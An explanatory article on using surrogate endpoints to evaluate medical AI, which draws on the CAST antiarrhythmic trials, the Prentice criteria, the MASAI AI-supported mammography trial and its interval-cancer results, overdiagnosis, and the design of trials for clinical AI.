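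*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Most of the extra deaths were from heart-rhythm problems, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. In a second trial, CAST-II, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on another such drug, moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't receive it.

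A trial that had measured only heartbeats would have called all three drugs a success.

### How to test a surrogate

A treatment can improve a surrogate that predicts death very well and still increase deaths, which is called the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose 5% of patients with few premature heartbeats die, compared with 10% of patients with many. Without treatment, half the patients are in each group, so 7.5% die. A drug reduces premature beats, so that 80% of patients have few. If nothing else changed, the death rate would fall to 6%. But the drug also kills 3% of patients in each group through a separate effect, so 9% die. Patients with few premature beats die less often than the others in both arms of the trial, at 5% against 10% without the drug and 8% against 13% with it.

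In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a way to detect such failures. Researchers usually state it as four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the target outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the target outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the target outcome.

The drug in the example fails the fourth criterion because, among patients with few premature beats, those who took it die more often (8% against 5%). This criterion is hard to establish. A trial may find no further difference only because it has too few patients. Sorting patients by a value measured after treatment also undoes the random assignment, since the patients who reach a given value on the drug may differ from those who reach it without the drug. The second criterion requires a trial that has already measured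 the target outcome, so the surrogate is unnecessary in that trial.

Bujkiewicz and colleagues therefore want evidence from many trials. They distinguish a *patient-level association*, in which patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, from a *trial-level association*, in which treatments with larger effects on the surrogate tend to have larger effects on the target outcome. Premature beats had a patient-level association, which doctors mistook for a trial-level one. The trial-level association matters more when choosing a treatment because it allows people to predict a new treatment's effect on the target outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

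Suppose that in past trials, each 10% reduction in the surrogate was associated with 4% fewer deaths, and that the prediction for a new trial is uncertain by 6 percentage points either way. A new treatment that reduces the surrogate by 12% should cut deaths by 4.8%, but the range runs from 10.8% fewer deaths to 1.2% more. The surrogate must fall by more than 15% for the whole range to show fewer deaths. If doctors would adopt the treatment only when the whole range shows at least 2% fewer deaths, the surrogate must fall by at least 20%. The minimum reduction needed is called the *surrogate threshold effect*, and trial planners can use it as a target.

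To estimate the trial-level association, Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend statistical models that allow for error in both effects and for the correlation between them within each trial. An ordinary regression through the trial results allows for neither and can make the surrogate look more certain than it is. Agencies disagree about how strong the association has to be. Germany's IQWiG sets a minimum correlation, while guidance for Britain's NICE suggests focusing on the predictions and their uncertainty. NICE's approach seems more useful, because a correlation of 0.85 doesn't show how many deaths a treatment would prevent.

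### Whether a surrogate for drugs works for an AI

Health agencies generally advise against assuming that a surrogate tested on one treatment or population will work for another. Bujkiewicz and colleagues add that a surrogate's association with the final outcome may hold in trials against placebo but not in trials against an active drug. Whether a surrogate from drug trials can still be used to judge software depends largely on what the software changes.

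Suppose an AI reminds doctors to prescribe a statin to patients who already qualify for one. Any benefit comes from a drug already studied in similar patients, so cholesterol should predict deaths about as well as it does in statin trials. The main doubt is whether the reminder distracts doctors from something else.

Survival after diagnosis can be misleading when an AI changes who gets a diagnosis. Suppose that 100 women are diagnosed with breast cancer and 80 of them survive for five years. An AI then finds 50 more cancers, none of which would ever have caused harm. Because those 50 women all survive, five-year survival rises from 80% to 87% (130 of 150), even though 20 women still die. The share of cancers found at an early stage would rise for the same reason. Survival after diagnosis is a fair outcome in a drug trial because everyone is diagnosed before being randomised. In a trial of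 diagnostic AI, diagnosis comes after randomisation, so researchers should count deaths or advanced cancers per person randomised.

Patients whom only the AI finds may also respond differently to treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in 22,641 patients of an AI that looks for a weakly pumping heart on an ECG. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients in the AI arm and 1.6% in the other. Drugs for this condition prolong life, but researchers tested them mostly on people who already had symptoms. The drugs may well help the extra 5 patients per 1,000 too, though probably by less if their disease is milder, and a count of diagnoses doesn't measure that benefit.

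Some AI systems measure the surrogate outcome themselves, as AIM-NASH does when it scores liver biopsies. Evidence that pathologists' scores predict patients' health doesn't automatically apply to the software's scores.

### MASAI and the cancers between screenings

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software at four Swedish sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found at screening.

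In the standard arm, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other arm, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas, which they were supposed to reveal only after reading the images themselves. For the highest-scoring 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both arms, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues.

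The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers found after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported them in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
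| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Random assignment makes these large effects credible. The 44% figure counts readings, not hours, so it would overstate the time saved if a reading with AI takes longer.

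The result for interval cancers is weaker than it first appears. The ratio between the arms was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more with AI-supported reading. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, ranging from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, or about 19 extra interval cancers in an arm of this size, and the result narrowly met that criterion.

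ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless claims that AI support "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The trial shows that halving the readings is unlikely to make interval cancers much more common. Whether it makes them rarer is still uncertain. The AI arm had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 against 59), but the researchers presented this comparison as descriptive.

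The effect may have changed during the trial. In Sánchez's interim results for the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 94 cancers with AI and 58 without among the remaining 26,000 women, or about 60% more with AI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the system and came to trust it. But detection in the standard arm also fell, to about 4.5 per 1,000. The same 16 radiologists read for both arms, rolling a die before each session to decide which, so habits formed with the AI could have affected their reading without it. Wang and Baiocchi warn about this kind of spillover, though the numbers are small enough that chance could explain both the rise in detection with AI and the fall without it.

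### What extra cancers are worth

*Overdiagnosis* means finding a real disease that would never have caused harm. It differs from a false alarm because the pathologist who sees cancer in the biopsy is right. An overdiagnosed woman may have surgery and radiotherapy that can't help her, and nobody can tell afterwards that she didn't need them.

MASAI's detection rates correspond to 140 extra cancers per 100,000 women. The table imagines two explanations for them.

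| Per 100,000 women screened with AI | None of the extra cancers would have caused harm | 100 of them would have caused harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra cancers found | 140 | 140 |
| Women treated for nothing | 140 | 40 |
| Women whom earlier treatment could help | 0 | 100 |
| Eventual reduction in later diagnoses | 0 | 100 |

The detection rate is the same in both columns. Even in the second column, earlier treatment won't save all 100 women, because doctors would have cured some of them anyway and others will die regardless. If it saves 10, the programme prevents those deaths but treats 40 women unnecessarily. People need both numbers to judge whether that is a good exchange, and they can reasonably disagree.

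By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the standard arm. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI arm had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the remaining difference of 65 comes from cancers found more than two years early or from overdiagnosis, and some comes from chance. The AI arm's higher sensitivity doesn't help to distinguish these explanations, because the researchers calculated sensitivity as cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found. If the AI had found 76 harmless cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

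Experts disagree about what the extra cancers mean. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes them as a sign of real benefit, since most were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Early detection would find cancers like these, but slow-growing cancers that never needed treatment would often look the same. Commentators on the interim results, quoted by medwireNews (2023), asked whether the additional *in situ* cancers, which haven't invaded the surrounding tissue, were overdiagnosed.

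The types of tumour found give mixed evidence on whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive in situ cancers, and AI-supported reading found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against 6 with standard reading. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. The total number of large tumours is better evidence, because overdiagnosis can't easily lower it. Counting both those found at screening and those found later, there were 82 in the AI arm and 96 in the standard arm. If this reduction of about 15% is real, some women benefited, but a difference of that size could also arise by chance.

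The next screening round could help show whether the extra cancers found with AI were early finds or harmless ones. If they were early finds, the standard arm should catch up as its own cancers grow. But this works only if radiologists keep reading that arm's mammograms without AI. If both arms get AI, the standard arm will catch up on the harmless cancers too, and the gap will close in either case. That could soon be a problem, because Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using the method.

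MASAI doesn't show whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths. None of its three main analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, and the trial is probably too small to detect a difference in them. If a tenth of the 355 women diagnosed in the standard arm died of the disease within ten years, that would be about 36 deaths. Preventing a fifth of them would save seven lives, a difference that could easily be obscured by chance. A trial with a good chance of detecting a reduction of a fifth would need to record about 630 deaths, and therefore enrol around a million women.

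Fewer interval cancers would plausibly indicate fewer deaths, and sparing women an aggressive cancer is worthwhile in itself. But to treat the interval-cancer rate as a validated surrogate for deaths, researchers would need several screening trials that measured both, and an effect on the rate that clears the threshold. MASAI's confidence interval for that effect includes zero, so the trial does not meet the second requirement.

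### How many systems have trials with patient outcomes

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Only three of these trials had a patient-centred primary outcome, such as death, major illness, readmission or quality of life. Of the rest, 28 measured accuracy or another surrogate, and the other three measured processes such as workflow.

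The 0.2% figure may be too low. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, which can miss trials that someone other than the manufacturer ran after the device went on sale. This search could overlook a trial like MASAI, which a university ran, although MASAI's interval cancers might not have counted as a patient-centred outcome under the study's definitions. The count also leaves out patient outcomes that trials measured as secondary outcomes. The denominator includes software that only sharpens images, for which a trial measuring deaths would make little sense. But even if the search missed nine trials in ten, the share would be only about 2%.

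Abulibdeh and colleagues contrast this with drugs, which they say nobody can adopt without proof of clinical impact. That overstates the standard for drugs, many of which reach the market on evidence from surrogate outcomes alone.

Taj and colleagues asked what happened when hospitals and clinics started using AI advice. They found nine studies up to May 2026, covering 110,452 patients and a separate trial of 50 doctors. Care usually improved in the ways the studies measured most directly. For example, in one randomised trial of 598 patients with sepsis, an alert cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3.

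The evidence on deaths was less consistent. All three non-randomised studies reported lower mortality, but only one of the six randomised trials did, and its benefit was concentrated in patients whom the algorithm had classed as high-risk. Some of the randomised trials weren't designed to detect a difference in deaths, so the AI systems may still have saved lives, but the discrepancy suggests caution about the non-randomised results. One of those studies compared patients according to whether a clinician had confirmed the alert, and clinicians who respond promptly may give better care in other ways.

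### Waiting for patient outcomes or acting without them

Insisting on patient outcomes means that patients go without a useful system while the trial runs. Suppose a region thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI would prevent 20 deaths a year and a 40% chance that it would cause 10. The expected benefit is 8 deaths prevented per year. The table compares three policies over ten years, assuming that a three-year trial would show whether the AI prevents or causes deaths and that hospitals would stop using it if it proved harmful.

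| Policy | Expected deaths prevented in ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Adopt everywhere now and never check | 80 |
| Wait three years for another region's trial, then decide | 84 |
| Give the AI to half the hospitals at random for three years, then decide | 96 |

Waiting is only slightly better than immediate adoption here, and if the trial took five years, waiting would prevent only 60 deaths. The randomised roll-out does best because half the patients get the likely benefit while researchers learn whether it is real. Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend *value-of-information analysis*, a formal version of this calculation, for deciding whether longer follow-up is worthwhile.

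The case for waiting is strongest when the outcome comes quickly or when adoption is hard to reverse. Deaths from sepsis mostly occur within weeks, so there is little reason for a trial of a sepsis alert to measure only the time to antibiotics. A breast-screening trial would need many years to measure deaths from breast cancer. Many countries are short of radiologists, and MASAI is good evidence that AI can reduce their reading without a large increase in missed cancers. That seems enough to justify adopting it where staff are scarce, but not to tell women that it will save lives. Regions that adopt it could still introduce it in random order, which would preserve a comparison group for a while.

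### Designing the trial

The researchers first have to choose whom or what to randomise.

| Unit | When it suits | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | The AI works on each case separately, as with mammograms | The same clinicians treat both groups and carry habits across |
| Clinician | The effect depends on learning | Colleagues share advice, and there may be few clinicians |
| Ward or hospital | A whole team responds to the AI | The trial needs more patients, and the wards may differ |

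A trial that randomises groups needs more patients than one that randomises individuals, because patients treated by the same team tend to have similar outcomes. With *m* patients in each group and a correlation of *r* between their outcomes, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 50 patients per group and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so a trial that would need 2,000 patients with individual randomisation needs nearly 4,000.

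Researchers must also look for the outcome equally hard in both arms. If doctors order more heart scans for patients whom the AI flags, the AI arm will have more diagnoses of heart disease even if patients in both arms are equally ill. Researchers can't correct this with routine records, so they should test everyone on a fixed schedule or use outcomes, such as death, that don't depend on how often patients are tested. The women in MASAI didn't know which arm they were in, so those in one arm had no reason to report a new lump sooner than those in the other.

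Trials should measure harms separately, including unnecessary biopsies, side effects of extra treatment and cases that clinicians miss because the AI didn't flag them. Trials with surrogate outcomes tend to be small and short, so they often miss rare or late harms. Follow-up should last long enough to detect these harms and to show how clinicians behave once the AI is no longer new.

Researchers who still choose a surrogate should say so. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, extend the standard checklist for trial reports with nine modified items and two new ones. Broadly, researchers should name the target outcome, explain why they used a surrogate and how good the evidence for it is, and discuss what it may have missed. Manyara and colleagues also encourage them to collect the target outcome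 as a secondary one, so that later researchers can test the surrogate. One item is about telling participants that the trial uses a surrogate, and the team found no published trial that reported doing this.

When the outcome can't be measured directly, as with pain in dementia, even a well-designed trial depends on an imperfect scale. To test the pain app PainChek, researchers could randomise nursing homes and have visiting raters, who don't know which homes use the app, score every resident on another scale. Errors that are equally common in both arms make a real difference between the arms look smaller, but they don't create a difference where there is none. If the raters' scale has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the app reduces the share of residents in pain from 40% to 30%, the measured shares will be 38% without the app and 31% with it.

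Errors that treatment causes are more dangerous. If staff who have the app give more opioids, the raters may mistake drowsiness for pain relief, so the trial should also measure drowsiness, falls, appetite and how much residents move about.
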